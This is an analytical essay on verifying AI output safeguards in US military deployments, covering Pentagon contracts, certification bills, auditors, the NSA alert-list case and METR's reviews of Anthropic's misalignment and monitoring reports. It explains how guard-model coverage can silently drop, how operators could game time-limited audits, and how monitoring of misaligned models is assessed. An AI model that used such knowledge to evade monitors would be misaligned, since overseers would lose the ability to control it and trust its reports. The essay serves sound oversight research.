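*Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports some of the wording of Google's contract with the Pentagon. According to the contract, the technology "is not intended for", and "should not be used for", mass surveillance inside the United States or autonomous weapons that lack proper human control. Experts told Nolan that these phrases impose no enforceable duty on the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal institute LawAI, read the terms as requiring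 Google to remove any technical safeguard that prevents the government from doing something lawful. He saw no such clause in the public part of OpenAI's contract, but he warned that the unpublished parts might undercut OpenAI's assurances. Google says it still opposes using AI for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons that humans don't adequately oversee.

Suppose the officer's network ran on Gemini under terms like these. Commanders find that a filter threshold of 0.7 blocks too many military options, so they ask for 0.95, and Google makes the change. Nobody has breached the contract, and Google could still truthfully say that every answer passes through its safety filters, although the filters might now stop almost nothing.

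There is a decent case for such a clause, because a commercial filter might block a bomb-disposal team's questions about explosives, and somebody has to be able to fix that quickly. But the clause, as reported, covers requests to remove a useful filter as well as requests to repair an overcautious one. Google or the department could publish how many requests the government has made and which types of filter they affected. Such a count would probably reveal little to an adversary, and outsiders could tell from it whether the filters Google describes are still close to the ones in use.

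Google's employees can object to the deal, but they would struggle to report a breach because they haven't read the contract and can't see the traffic. A researcher at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, told Nolan that many colleagues didn't know about the contract and that staff worried about uses they could not see or verify. Around a thousand people had signed a letter of protest by early May.

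### A signature every 90 days

Requiring a company to sign a promise again at regular intervals can make the promise firmer. Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand have proposed this for the Pentagon's largest AI suppliers in the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act of 2026. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, reports that the requirement would apply, with some further conditions, to companies with AI deals worth $100 million or more. The defense secretary would have 180 days to issue detailed rules.

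Companies would have to disclose their security practices, who has access to their models' weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves), and past cases in which a model evaded safeguards or acted on its own. At least every 90 days, they would certify that this information was still accurate and complete. They would report national security incidents, such as the theft of weights, within 72 hours of discovery. They would report material vulnerabilities and worrying model behavior within seven days of discovering that the issue was material.

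The bill was still a proposal when Vincent wrote about it on October 8. Gillibrand has put the same two reporting deadlines into a separate bill, according to a press release from her office. Banks has also worked on a reporting measure for the annual defense policy bill, according to Fox's *Sen. Jim Banks warns of Chinese insider threats in US AI labs*, so some version could become law that way.

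The bill would give the Pentagon more information than it has now. It would help outsiders less, because the reports would go to the Pentagon and the bill focuses mainly on theft and sabotage. A company could file perfect certificates about who can copy its weights without disclosing how often its guard model runs.

The seven-day deadline also depends on what the company can see. If Claude had recommended a reckless strike through Maven, Anthropic could not have discovered it, so the seven days would never have started. Palantir or another company with access to the traffic would have to bear the obligation. The duties fall on contractors, although most of the red lines restrict what the department does.

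Even a carefully prepared certificate can become outdated before the next one is signed. Under the department's 30-day rule for adopting new models, the model a company certified in January may not be the one in use in March.

### When a certificate is false

American law already punishes contractors for some false statements to the government. Under the False Claims Act, anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for federal payment owes three times the government's loss plus a penalty for each claim. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth, so an executive who signs a claim without checking whether it is true can be liable.

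Under the Act, a private person can also sue on the government's behalf and usually keeps between 15% and 30% of what the government recovers. The Act forbids employers to retaliate.

The Justice Department has applied the Act to contractors that misstated their computer security. The clearest example is MORSECORP, a Massachusetts defense contractor that had to score its own compliance with 110 security requirements on a scale from −203 to 110. In January 2021, it reported a score of 104. In July 2022, an outside consultant told the company that its actual score was −142. MORSECORP did not correct the figure until June 2023, three months after the government subpoenaed it. In 2025, it settled the case, which a whistleblower had started, for $4.6 million.

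A reviewer who reports only to the operator can't protect anyone else. The consultant was competent and probably independent, but the finding changed nothing in the government's records for almost a year.

Two other cases also began with people who had worked inside and knew things an outsider could not have learned from the certificates. Aerojet Rocketdyne, which makes rocket engines, paid $9 million in 2022 to settle a suit by a former cybersecurity executive. Pennsylvania State University paid $1.25 million in 2024 after the former chief information officer of its Applied Research Laboratory sued.

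These cases concern data protection, and applying them to output checks would raise several difficulties. The false statement has to matter to the government's decision to pay. The Supreme Court held in *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016) that if the government keeps paying despite knowing of a violation, that is strong evidence that the violation didn't matter. An operator that loosened a filter at the department's request would therefore have a good defense, unlike one that secretly switched off a contractually required guard model to save money.

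If OpenAI ran no safety stack at all, a case under the Act would probably depend on what it had told the department in the contract, invoices or certificates, not on its blog post, which isn't a claim for payment. Outsiders can't read most of those documents. The Act also doesn't apply to the department itself. If officials used a model for surveillance that the contract forbids, there would be no false claim by a contractor to sue over.

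An employee who finds the breach in classified records also can't give them to a lawyer who lacks a clearance or a need to know. Anyone else who has to examine the evidence must have both too.

### What a penalty adds to a promise

A penalty gives the person who signs a reason to find out whether the statement is true. An executive who faces personal embarrassment and a multimillion-dollar claim is more likely to ask the engineers what the threshold is. Lawyers will also want the promise to be specific, because nobody can safely certify "appropriate safeguards" without knowing how a court would interpret the phrase. But a penalty can also lead lawyers to make the promise so narrow that the company can hardly break it.

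How far a penalty deters cheating depends on the chance of being caught. Suppose the operator of the officer's network could save $2 million a year by quietly running the guard model on only 5% of answers, and would owe $6 million if anyone found out. A purely calculating operator would cheat if

probability of detection × penalty < gain from cheating

With these numbers, cheating pays whenever the chance of detection is below one in three. If the chance is 5%, the expected penalty is $300,000, and the operator comes out $1.7 million ahead on average. Raising the penalty to $20 million at the same 5% chance would bring the expected penalty to only $1 million, while keeping the original penalty and raising the chance of detection to 40% would bring it to $2.4 million.

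Real companies also fear losing the contract and their reputation, and most employees don't want to commit fraud. Those motives discourage cheating, but a company loses its contract or reputation only if someone discovers the breach. Many failures aren't deliberate. An operator that doesn't know its guard model has stopped running will sign the certificate in good faith, and no penalty will make it fix a fault nobody has noticed.

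To detect a breach, someone has to know both what the operator promised and what the system is doing. On the officer's network, the engineer who sets the threshold and the executive who signs the certificate may each have seen only their own part, and the officer has seen neither the threshold nor the certificate. If the logs recorded the threshold, a cleared auditor could compare it with the certificate.

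Congress could also make it safer for the engineer to speak. A House draft would have the Defense Department set up a process for protected disclosures about AI incidents, according to the law firm Wiley's *New AI Incident Reporting Framework Proposed for DOD*. Service members, civilian employees, contractors and subcontractors at any tier could use it. The process would help an engineer most if her employer had shown her what it certified.

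## Government auditors with security clearances

A cleared auditor could answer many of the questions that a certificate leaves open. The US government already employs auditors who inspect secret programs. To examine a safeguard pipeline, they would need a security clearance, a legal right of access, technical skill, and independence from whoever runs the system.

To inspect the officer's network, an auditor with a clearance would also need a need-to-know decision, separate approval if the planning belongs to a special access program, and a secure room for reading the evidence.

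A legal right of access matters most when the operator doesn't want to cooperate. Without one, the operator can dismiss a cleared consultant who asks unwelcome questions. Even an auditor's right to the department's records may not cover the guard model's code if an integrator owns it.

The auditor also has to know what to look for, because a clean log could mean that the guard model has stopped working.

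An inspector's independence depends on who runs the pipeline. One who answers to the defense secretary is an outsider if a company runs it, but not if the Defense Department does, because she would then be examining her own boss's system.

### Four bodies that could do the work

| Body | Clearance | Right of access | Technical skill | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon inspector general | Cleared staff | Broad, but the defense secretary can halt sensitive audits | Mainly audit and evaluation | Inside the department; also reports to Congress |
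| Government Accountability Office (GAO) | Cleared staff | Broad, with limits on intelligence records | Mainly documents and interviews in its AI reviews | Works for Congress |
| Operational test office | Cleared staff, but less secure workspace since 2025 | Broad, for the programs it oversees | Experts in weapons testing, far fewer than before | Inside the department; also reports to Congress |
| Congressional committees | Members need none; their staff do | Subpoenas and control of funds | Little of their own | Separate branch, with party loyalties |

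The Pentagon's inspector general can examine most of the department's records. But the defense secretary can legally stop an audit that requires access to operational plans or intelligence, and Congress then receives notice. Much of what officers ask a model on a classified network probably falls into those two categories. The president can also remove inspectors general, and in January 2025 President Trump dismissed the Pentagon's, Robert Storch, along with more than a dozen others.

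Two months earlier, Storch's office, the DoD Office of Inspector General, had published an evaluation of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which leads the department's work on AI. It found that the CDAO was overdue in producing an AI policy and a plan for carrying out the department's AI strategy. This oversight was useful, but it concerned paperwork, which an inspector could review without sending a prompt to a model.

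GAO is more independent because it works for Congress. Agencies must give it the records it needs, and it can sue if they refuse, though not over activities that the president has designated as foreign intelligence. Requests for highly sensitive information can still cause problems. In its *Audit of DoD Processes and Procedures for Addressing Information Requests* (2025), the inspector general's office recommended that Pentagon officials and GAO agree on procedures for such requests. The Pentagon's director of administration and management accepted the recommendations addressed to him.

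GAO has seen classified material about military AI. For *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), its staff helped review a classified list of more than 200 AI-related activities at the department and chose four for close study. GAO also studied nine acquisitions from civilian agencies. For all 13, it analyzed a total of 44 contracts and agreements and interviewed officials. GAO wanted to learn how agencies buy AI, so it had no particular reason to test the systems. An audit of output checks would also have to run chosen outputs through the guard model.

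GAO can't force anyone to act on its findings. At its latest annual count, 1,567 of its recommendations to the department were still open, including 53 high-priority ones, according to Legis1.

The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation is the only one of the four whose main business is testing. Congress created it in 1983 after scandals over failed weapons, including the M16 rifle in Vietnam. The military services run their own tests, while the office sets policy, oversees tests of major programs and reports on whether the weapons work. Its approach suits checking a safeguard pipeline, but its job is to assess weapons, and a chatbot that drafts options for a staff officer may not count as a weapon.

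Congressional committees have the strongest powers on paper. They can issue subpoenas, write new access rights into law and withhold money, but only with the support of their majority. Individual members, especially those in the minority, can often do little more than write letters. In August 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats in the minority, sent Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth a letter with 26 questions about the test office and gave him two weeks to answer.

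### The NSA's alert list

An earlier case of secret oversight had several of these properties, and the overseers were still wrong for more than two years. It involved a database of telephone records, not a language model, but the claim at issue was similar. An agency said its system applied a check, and its overseers could not easily see whether it did.

In May 2006, a secret court that authorizes surveillance for intelligence purposes allowed the National Security Agency (NSA) to collect telephone companies' call records in bulk. The records showed which numbers had been in contact and when, but not what anyone said. Most of them belonged to people who were not under investigation, so the court allowed the NSA to search the archive only by starting with a phone number for which specific facts supported a "reasonable, articulable suspicion" of a link to certain terrorist groups.

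The NSA also kept an alert list of phone numbers that interested its counterterrorism analysts. Every day, software compared the list with new call records and notified analysts of any match. In August 2006, the NSA told the court that the foreign numbers on the list had passed the suspicion test and that the domestic ones qualified under related rules. It repeated this description in every later report through December 2008.

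Most of the numbers had not passed such a test. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (2009) recorded in its order of March 2, 2009 that only 1,935 of the 17,835 numbers on the list, or about 11%, had approval on January 15 of that year. The government gave the same figures in the Department of Justice's *Memorandum of the United States in Response to the Court's Order* (2009) and admitted there that its descriptions had been inaccurate.

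The court's rule applied to access to "archived data", and the NSA traced the false description to that term. NSA staff normally used it for data already stored in the databases that analysts search, so they concluded that the rule didn't cover records that were still arriving. An agency lawyer reviewed and approved the alert procedures in May 2006.

That August, an NSA lawyer drafted the first report to the court and described the list incorrectly. He asked colleagues to make sure everything in the report was "absolutely true", but nobody corrected the description. According to the NSA, its lawyers and technical staff had never fully understood what each other meant by the terms in the report, and no single person had a complete technical understanding of the system.

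The court wrote that the NSA's reading of its rule "strains credulity". On that reading, the NSA could decide when the rule applied, because it decided when to archive a record.

The government had designed the software so that only approved numbers could trigger an automatic search of the archive for further contacts. The NSA reviewed all 275 reports it had sent to other agencies from the program and found none that came from a search starting with an unapproved number, so the damage to individuals may have been smaller than the 89% share of unapproved numbers suggests. But the daily comparison was itself a forbidden use of the records, and from January 2008 it showed analysts the American numbers that had been in contact with listed ones.

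**How the error surfaced.** On January 9, 2009, Justice Department lawyers discussed how the alert list worked with the NSA at a briefing there. They emailed the same day to ask whether they had understood correctly. The NSA largely confirmed their understanding on January 14, and the Justice Department notified the court the next day. The NSA then tried to repair the software, discovered that it had loaded the wrong list, and shut the process down on January 24.

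The lawyers, who knew the rule, found the error once they listened to people who knew the software. They did not need a leak or new legal power.

The judges had authority over the program, didn't answer to the NSA and could read Top Secret filings, but they missed the problem because they were reading descriptions of the system and had no technical staff examining the system itself. They renewed the program roughly every 90 days. At a hearing in August 2006, an NSA witness affirmed that the first report was true and accurate to the best of their knowledge. The court acknowledged that, given the program's size, it had to "rely heavily on the government" to monitor compliance.

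The NSA's own lawyers had access to the engineers, but they weren't independent and apparently didn't understand the software well enough. The engineers understood their parts of the system but thought the rule didn't apply to the alert list, so they had no reason to report a problem.

A very small test would probably have revealed the problem. An auditor who picked two numbers at random from the list in January 2009 and looked up whether each had passed would have had about a 99% chance of finding at least one that had not. The reported totals were another clue. The NSA told the court that the list held 27,090 numbers in early November 2008, but the actual list held 17,835 ten weeks later. The larger figure had come from a different table, of approved numbers.

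The same kind of sampling would work on the officer's network. Suppose the operator claims that every answer passes through the guard model, but 5% skip it. A random sample of 59 answers would have about a 95% chance of including at least one unchecked answer. The auditor would have to draw the sample from a separate record of what users received, because the guard model's own log would contain only checked answers.

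Further checks found other faults. In April 2008, 31 NSA analysts had unknowingly searched the records using 2,373 foreign phone identifiers that nobody had tested against the suspicion standard. The NSA retrained them and changed the search tool so that analysts had to turn on access deliberately. One analyst then failed to install the new version. Two others used another 280 untested identifiers between December 2008 and January 2009, apparently with both the training and the new software in place.

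The NSA's director ordered an end-to-end review of the system. The review found a second automated tool that had been running searches using unapproved numbers since May 2006. The court also cited another case, in which a filter meant to prevent overcollection had not worked since its site was activated in July 2008. The NSA did not establish this until January 2009, about six months later.

Judge Reggie Walton refused to accept "the mere introduction of technological remedies" as proof that the NSA had solved the problem. He let the agency keep collecting records because the government insisted that the program was vital, but he barred analysts from searching them unless the government got the court's permission, case by case. In an emergency that threatened someone's life, the government could search first and report to the court by 5 p.m. on the next business day.

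To regain normal access, the government had to report the full results of its review and explain what the program had achieved. It also had to swear that it had tested its technical fixes and that they worked. This was a better standard than the earlier one, which had required only a description of the process.

Restoring access took most of the year. At the end of April, the NSA reported further violations, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. In July, the government still had to ask the court before searching from specific numbers. By the end of October, Walton was allowing authorized analysts to share their search results with trained colleagues.

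Overseers with security clearances eventually found and corrected the error, but outsiders without clearances had no way to know about it for more than four years. Intelligence officials declassified the documents in September 2013, three months after Edward Snowden's leaks revealed the program.

An AI operator could make the same mistake in good faith. A company's lawyers might promise that the guard model checks every "output", while its engineers use that word only for the final answer on the screen. Target lists that the model sends directly to another program would then go unchecked, even though both groups believed the company was keeping its promise. An auditor could catch this by asking an engineer to trace one target list from the model to its destination.

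### The shrinking test office

The government has fewer people to do this kind of work than it had two years ago. In May 2025, Hegseth ordered a reorganization of the test office that cut its authorized civilian posts from 126 to 30 and ended its contractor support within seven days, according to Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. The office had recovered part of the loss by January 2026, when the posts listed in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) added up to 45.

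The size of the cut depends on the starting point. A fall from 126 posts to 45 is a 64% cut. But GAO's table lists only 89 posts for May 2025, and a defense official quoted in Defense News' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* said that 82 civilians were working there before the order. Measured against those 82 civilians, the cut is about 45%.

The office's oversight list also shrank, from 265 programs in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. Some programs left the list because testing had finished or the department had canceled them, and the office decided that others no longer needed its oversight. Even so, there are now about four programs for each civilian post, up from two or three before the staff cut.

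Officers who assess individual weapons told GAO that they had more programs to cover, programs outside their expertise, or both. They also lost access to test data for about two months when contractor support ended, because a contractor managed the database. Having less secure workspace made it harder to oversee classified programs, and would seriously hinder anyone inspecting a model on a Secret network.

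The cyber unit, whose staff may be the best placed to understand a wrapper, fell from 10 posts to five but had returned to nine by January 2026. However, the reorganization eliminated the directorate that had handled emerging technologies and the senior deputy directors, whose rank had put them roughly level with a two-star general in disagreements with a military service.

Hegseth argued that the office did redundant and nonessential work that slowed the delivery of good weapons to troops, and the department estimated that the changes would save more than $300 million a year. He made the broader case in a speech that November: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." Soldiers can die while waiting for a better weapon. GAO also found that the changes had streamlined some processes, and it did not identify any weapon that had reached troops with a flaw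 the old office would have caught.

Former senior defense officials told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the cuts might speed up fielding, but at the risk of losing independent oversight (*Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'*). Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, called the move "reckless and damaging". Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, connected the cuts directly to language models. In 2025, after the department awarded contracts to four AI companies, she told DefenseScoop that testing and risk assessment normally take much longer than those awards had allowed. She said that independent assessment of suppliers' claims had always been a core requirement for military and safety-critical systems.

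The argument about speed is a better reason to change how software is tested than to test it less. A department that adopts new models within 30 days can't wait for a year-long trial, but a small team with a permanent right of access could rerun the same tests after each update. That team would need people, data and a secure room, and the test office lost some of each.

### The missing public reports

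The test office's unclassified annual reports were its most useful product for most outsiders. By July 31, 2026, the office had removed all of them from its website, according to the letter from Warren and Norcross (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). The two lawmakers noted that the reports had never been classified and asked what analysis had led to their removal.

They also argued that the removal defied the law. The passage they quote requires the office's director to give Congress an unclassified version of any classified or otherwise restricted report. It doesn't mention a website, so the department might be able to comply without publishing the reports. Lawmakers' staff could then still read them, but university researchers would depend on someone in Congress to share them.

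A cleared auditor helps the public only if some of the findings are published. An audit of the officer's network could publish the coverage, the detection rate and the number of times commanders switched off the guard model, while keeping the prompts, war plans and examples secret. An adversary might learn something from a low detection rate, particularly if the check is meant to stop intruders. The risk seems smaller if the check is meant to catch escalatory advice to the department's own planners.

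### Three people for responsible AI

The department also has a Responsible AI Division within the CDAO. The division is supposed to build trust in military AI through assessment, testing and monitoring, so an auditor would probably rely on its records, though it is not an independent auditor itself. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on October 14, 2026, examined how the department carries out its responsible-AI policy. Officials had counted 378 uses of AI across the department by February.

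EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that by the same month, the division had filled only three of its 10 authorized posts. Officials thought the division was unlikely to fill the rest during its restructuring. The council that coordinates this work across the department did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025. Officials attributed the gap to other priorities, including a toolkit for generative AI.

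GAO surveyed 10 parts of the department about one AI system each. Seven respondents said someone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment, and three didn't know. Four said their offices had not identified operational risks. Ten systems can't represent the whole department, and GAO's survey relied on respondents' accounts of their systems. The three "don't know" answers are still informative, because respondents have little reason to pretend not to know about a safeguard.

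According to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a Marine Corps respondent wrote that the responsible-AI tools were not available in the classified environment. An Air Force respondent wrote that suppliers' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics. If those problems are common, an auditor with a clearance and full legal authority could still lack the tools and information needed to test a guard model.

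The department agreed with GAO's recommendations to give the council a charter and address the staff shortage. But GAO notes that under the department's January 2026 AI strategy, responsible AI means using models free from usage-policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications. A division that follows this definition might try to remove a supplier's filter instead of verifying that it works.

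### Testing duties in directives and laws

The Pentagon's best-known rule on testing autonomy is Directive 3000.09, which covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. The version of January 25, 2023, required developers to verify these weapons rigorously and test them under realistic conditions before fielding them. It also required further testing after significant changes to a system. The test office had to evaluate whether the weapons under its oversight met the standard.

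This duty would miss much of what language models do. The directive defined an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The officer's chatbot only writes text, and she decides what to do with it. Maven is a harder case because the directive counted systems that suggest or prioritize targets for a human operator as semi-autonomous weapons. A lawyer could argue that a model doing this work must be tested as a weapon. Another could reply that Maven is planning software and that the weapon is the missile someone fires afterward.

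Even a clear testing duty would not necessarily lead to an outside audit. The test office's role under the directive depended on which systems it oversaw. In February 2026, its oversight list included only 15 of about 110 programs in the middle tier of acquisition, a faster route for developing and fielding new systems. Officers in the test office told GAO that the services might use this route to avoid some testing requirements. GAO suggested that Congress consider whether the law should explicitly require oversight of middle-tier and classified programs.

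Congress can add such duties through the annual defense authorization act, but it has had trouble enforcing those it has already imposed. The act for fiscal 2026 required the defense secretary to request enough money for the test office to do its job. Warren and Norcross say GAO's audit shows the department isn't meeting this requirement. Congress also directed the office, in the statement accompanying the 2026 spending law, to report within 60 days on how the reorganization had affected testing, but the office had not submitted that report by May.

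Lawmakers have looked for ways to make such demands harder to ignore. By July 2026, the House and Senate had each drafted a defense authorization act for fiscal 2027. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, writes that the Senate version in particular contained many reporting requirements, along with limits on officials' travel until they met set objectives. Travel limits may get late reports delivered, but for the reports to be useful, a law on AI checks would also have to let a named auditor enter the network, choose the test cases and publish the resulting rates.

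## Private reviewers admitted by the operator

An operator can also let reviewers in voluntarily. An AI company might invite a research group to read its internal documents or inspect its monitoring software and then publish an opinion. Unlike government auditors, who have a legal right of access, private reviewers need the operator's consent. The operator usually decides what they may see and for how long, and may be able to withhold some of the findings.

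Public companies also choose and pay their financial auditors, but the law requires them to be audited, whereas the operator of a safeguard pipeline can generally decline a review. AI companies' plans often leave out even internal checking. Stelling and colleagues scored 12 published safety policies, and seven got 0% for involving internal auditors.

If operators can block publication, the public record will be misleading even when every reviewer is honest. Suppose ten operators each admit a reviewer, five get bad reviews, and four of those five block publication. The public would see six reviews, five of them favorable. If the operators had announced all ten reviews in advance, people would at least know that four were missing.

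### What each level of access can establish

A reviewer may get anything from a public account to the operator's live records. Each level of access helps verify different parts of the claim that a system checks its outputs.

| Access | What a reviewer can establish | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Public queries | How the commercial version responds to test prompts | Nearly everything about the secure deployment |
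| Internal documents | Which check the operator believes it runs, and how it defines a bad output | Whether the running system matches the documents |
| Staff interviews | Who can switch the check off, and whether lawyers and engineers use the same definitions | Whatever the staff don't know or won't say |
| Configuration and code | That the check has been built, where its threshold is, and whether a flag should block an answer | Whether this code is running, and how much traffic skips it |
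| Live records | Coverage, the version in use, and what happened to flagged answers | The detection rate, because a missed output leaves no flag |

A reviewer who can read everything may therefore be unable to measure the detection rate. She could look for missed outputs by reading answers that the guard model passed, but this is slow. If 1% of answers are bad and the guard model flags 80% of those and 5% of the good ones, she would have to read about 470 passed answers to find one bad one. Running known bad outputs through the guard model would be much quicker, but she would need permission to use the system as well as read about it.

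METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has worked at several of these levels. Anthropic gave METR redacted and unredacted drafts of its report, along with other material, for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). For a review in March 2026, METR (2026) received five passages omitted from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. Rein and Kaufman (2026) had much closer access for *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*. They spent three weeks examining OpenAI's code, configuration and documents and interviewing about a dozen staff, and they found gaps that outsiders could not have seen.

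### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic regularly publishes risk reports, which argue that the chance of its models causing a catastrophe is low. METR's review of the February 2026 report (2026) examined the section on AI automating research. METR agreed that the risk was very low but thought the report's evidence was inadequate, so it relied on other evidence, including its own tests of the model. METR also noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". The error was small, but a reader who saw only a summary of the survey would have had trouble finding it.

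Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) is more relevant to output checks. One section covers misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers didn't intend. According to the contents list, an appendix describes how the company monitors internal use of its models and evaluates some of that monitoring. The public version has redactions, but METR read the internal version.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's verdict in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low in July. But they attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited abilities, not to safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

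After reading examples in the internal report that Anthropic had withheld from the public, METR concluded that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers of METR's review can learn this without seeing the examples, but they have to trust METR's judgment of them.

Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it. According to Jurkovic and colleagues, it made no redactions, and METR made minor changes after the company's feedback but kept all its conclusions. A company has little reason to let a reviewer invent criticism of its monitoring, so the finding is fairly credible. However, METR based the review solely on Anthropic's internal report, so it could judge whether the company's argument was sound but could not measure how much activity the monitors covered.

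METR had more access for a second review of the August report, which covered the report's section on automated research. Anthropic shared the private version of the report and extensive other non-public data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But METR thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

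All three reviews accepted Anthropic's conclusion but criticized parts of its case. An honest reviewer would write much the same thing if the risk was low and the company had made a poor argument for that, so the reviews don't show that METR was being polite to its host.

### Reviewers with desks at the company

On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that a METR team would get "employee-like access". Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. The company therefore wants evaluators to see this information and publish "evidence and reasoned conclusions". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received Anthropic equipment and workspace.

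Under the new terms, Anthropic gave up its veto over what METR publishes and can require redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and details of model architecture, according to a Ukrainian article, *Anthropic lets independent researchers look "under the hood"* (Syzov, 2026). METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

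Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejected that comparison a month before the terms came out. A bank can't dismiss its regulator, but Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and isn't independent enough. He quotes METR's disclosure that some of its employees have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research center that hosts some of them. He argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to withdraw.

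METR's published criticisms suggest that these ties haven't silenced it, but they can't show what METR might have found with more staff, or what it would do if a harsh report put its access at risk. Gyges's point about authority seems the strongest, because the company could ask even an honest and skilled reviewer to leave.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) proposes a partial remedy for reviewers' weak independence. She argues that they should publish as much of their evidence and method as possible, so that other scientists can form their own views and notice an evaluator who is too friendly to the company. Cotra, who worked on one of METR's investigations, also doubts that "verification" is the right aim yet, because companies' safety claims are often too imprecise to confirm or refute. She is writing about the risk of losing control of AI, which researchers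 have no settled way to measure. The share of answers that a guard model checks is easier to measure, so verifying a claim that it checks 95% of them doesn't have to wait for better science.

Reviewers at a model company can't see more than the company does, and Anthropic can't see how the Defense Department uses Claude. Even if the six METR employees read every file at Anthropic, they wouldn't see any of the answers Claude gave through Maven. To learn about those answers, they would need security clearances and an invitation from Palantir or the department. OpenAI says it runs its own classifiers for the department, so it might be able to show a cleared reviewer more than Anthropic could.

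### How much assurance a review provides

"Reviewed" could mean a week spent reading documents or a year of unrestricted access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Miles Brundage et al., January 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels to make the difference clear. At higher levels, the auditor has deeper access and relies less on the company's word. The lowest level, AAL-1, involves time-limited audits of particular systems. The highest, AAL-4, involves continuous verification that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor.

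A time-limited audit can go out of date as quickly as a certificate. On the border-crisis officer's network, an operator that knew the audit dates could even send every answer to the guard model that week and go back to sending 5% afterward.

To rule out that kind of deception, the auditor would have to choose when to look and which outputs to test, and compare the results with records that the operator couldn't edit. Few customers would welcome that on a war-planning network. A lower level may still be worth having if the operator's most likely failing is carelessness, because a careless operator won't hide problems before the visit. The published report should state the level so that nobody mistakes a short visit for continuous monitoring.

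### Turner's framework for government contracts

Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, has proposed making review a condition of government AI contracts. His *A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts* is a draft company policy he originally wrote with Google in mind. Its two red lines prohibit the company's AI from selecting and engaging targets without appropriate human control over each engagement, and from building profiles of individuals from bulk data unless they are already specific subjects of investigation.

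Any use that might involve either red line would have to run on the company's own cloud or on customer servers that stay connected to the company. The company would keep its monitoring and classifiers and could suspend the service within 72 hours. Air-gapped networks could get only narrow models for tasks such as translation or maintenance, on licenses that expire after 12 months. If a customer demanded "all lawful use", the company would ask for the legal memos that justify the intended uses. A neutral auditor acceptable to both sides would verify compliance.

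Inside the company, a body of seven people, mostly AI researchers, would review the contracts but could not block them. The chief scientist or chief executive could go ahead despite a finding of non-compliance, but would have to explain the decision in writing. An annual report to the company's AI employees would include the number of these overrides. The body could veto only the removal or modification of the monitoring, classifiers and other tools that detect violations. The company could change output filters through the normal review process.

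The count could matter because engineers can act on it. An employee assigned to a government project could ask whether it complied, and could stop working on it if the answer was "non-compliant, leadership override". An executive who overrode many findings could therefore run short of engineers.

But the public would not see the count. Turner also wants a company lawyer to attend all the body's deliberations so that attorney-client privilege protects them. The company could then choose which findings to show a court. Turner offers this as a reason for companies to accept the plan, but it would also let a company reveal the favorable findings and keep the rest secret.

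A count of zero would also be hard to interpret. It could mean that every contract complied, that the body was too timid to object, or that it ran out of time, since a contract may proceed if the body issues no hold or finding within ten business days. Turner partly addresses this by having the report include how many contracts were reviewed and how often someone restricted the body's access.

The customer may also refuse. Turner expected that the Pentagon "wouldn't want terms at all", and his plan requires the supplier to keep the kind of control over guardrails that reportedly counted against Anthropic. If one company insisted on his terms and its competitors didn't, the work might go to a company with no review body. The plan would be stronger if several large suppliers adopted it together or if Congress made it law, and Turner asks how his draft should inform legislation.

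His rule about connected servers also raises a practical problem, because a cloud for Secret information connects only to SIPRNet and cleared employees would have to do the monitoring from inside. The draft allows for this by requiring that cleared company staff keep access to the deployment.

### Evaluators the company can't refuse

The SAFE AI Act, a draft bill in Congress, would place government evaluators inside AI companies whether or not the companies invited them. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes it as a discussion draft with one Republican backer. The bill would also create a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models, and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

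This would answer Gyges's complaint about authority, because a company could not remove a government evaluator for being critical. An evaluator from the Commerce Department would also be independent of the company and the Pentagon, though Commerce and the Pentagon both answer to the president.

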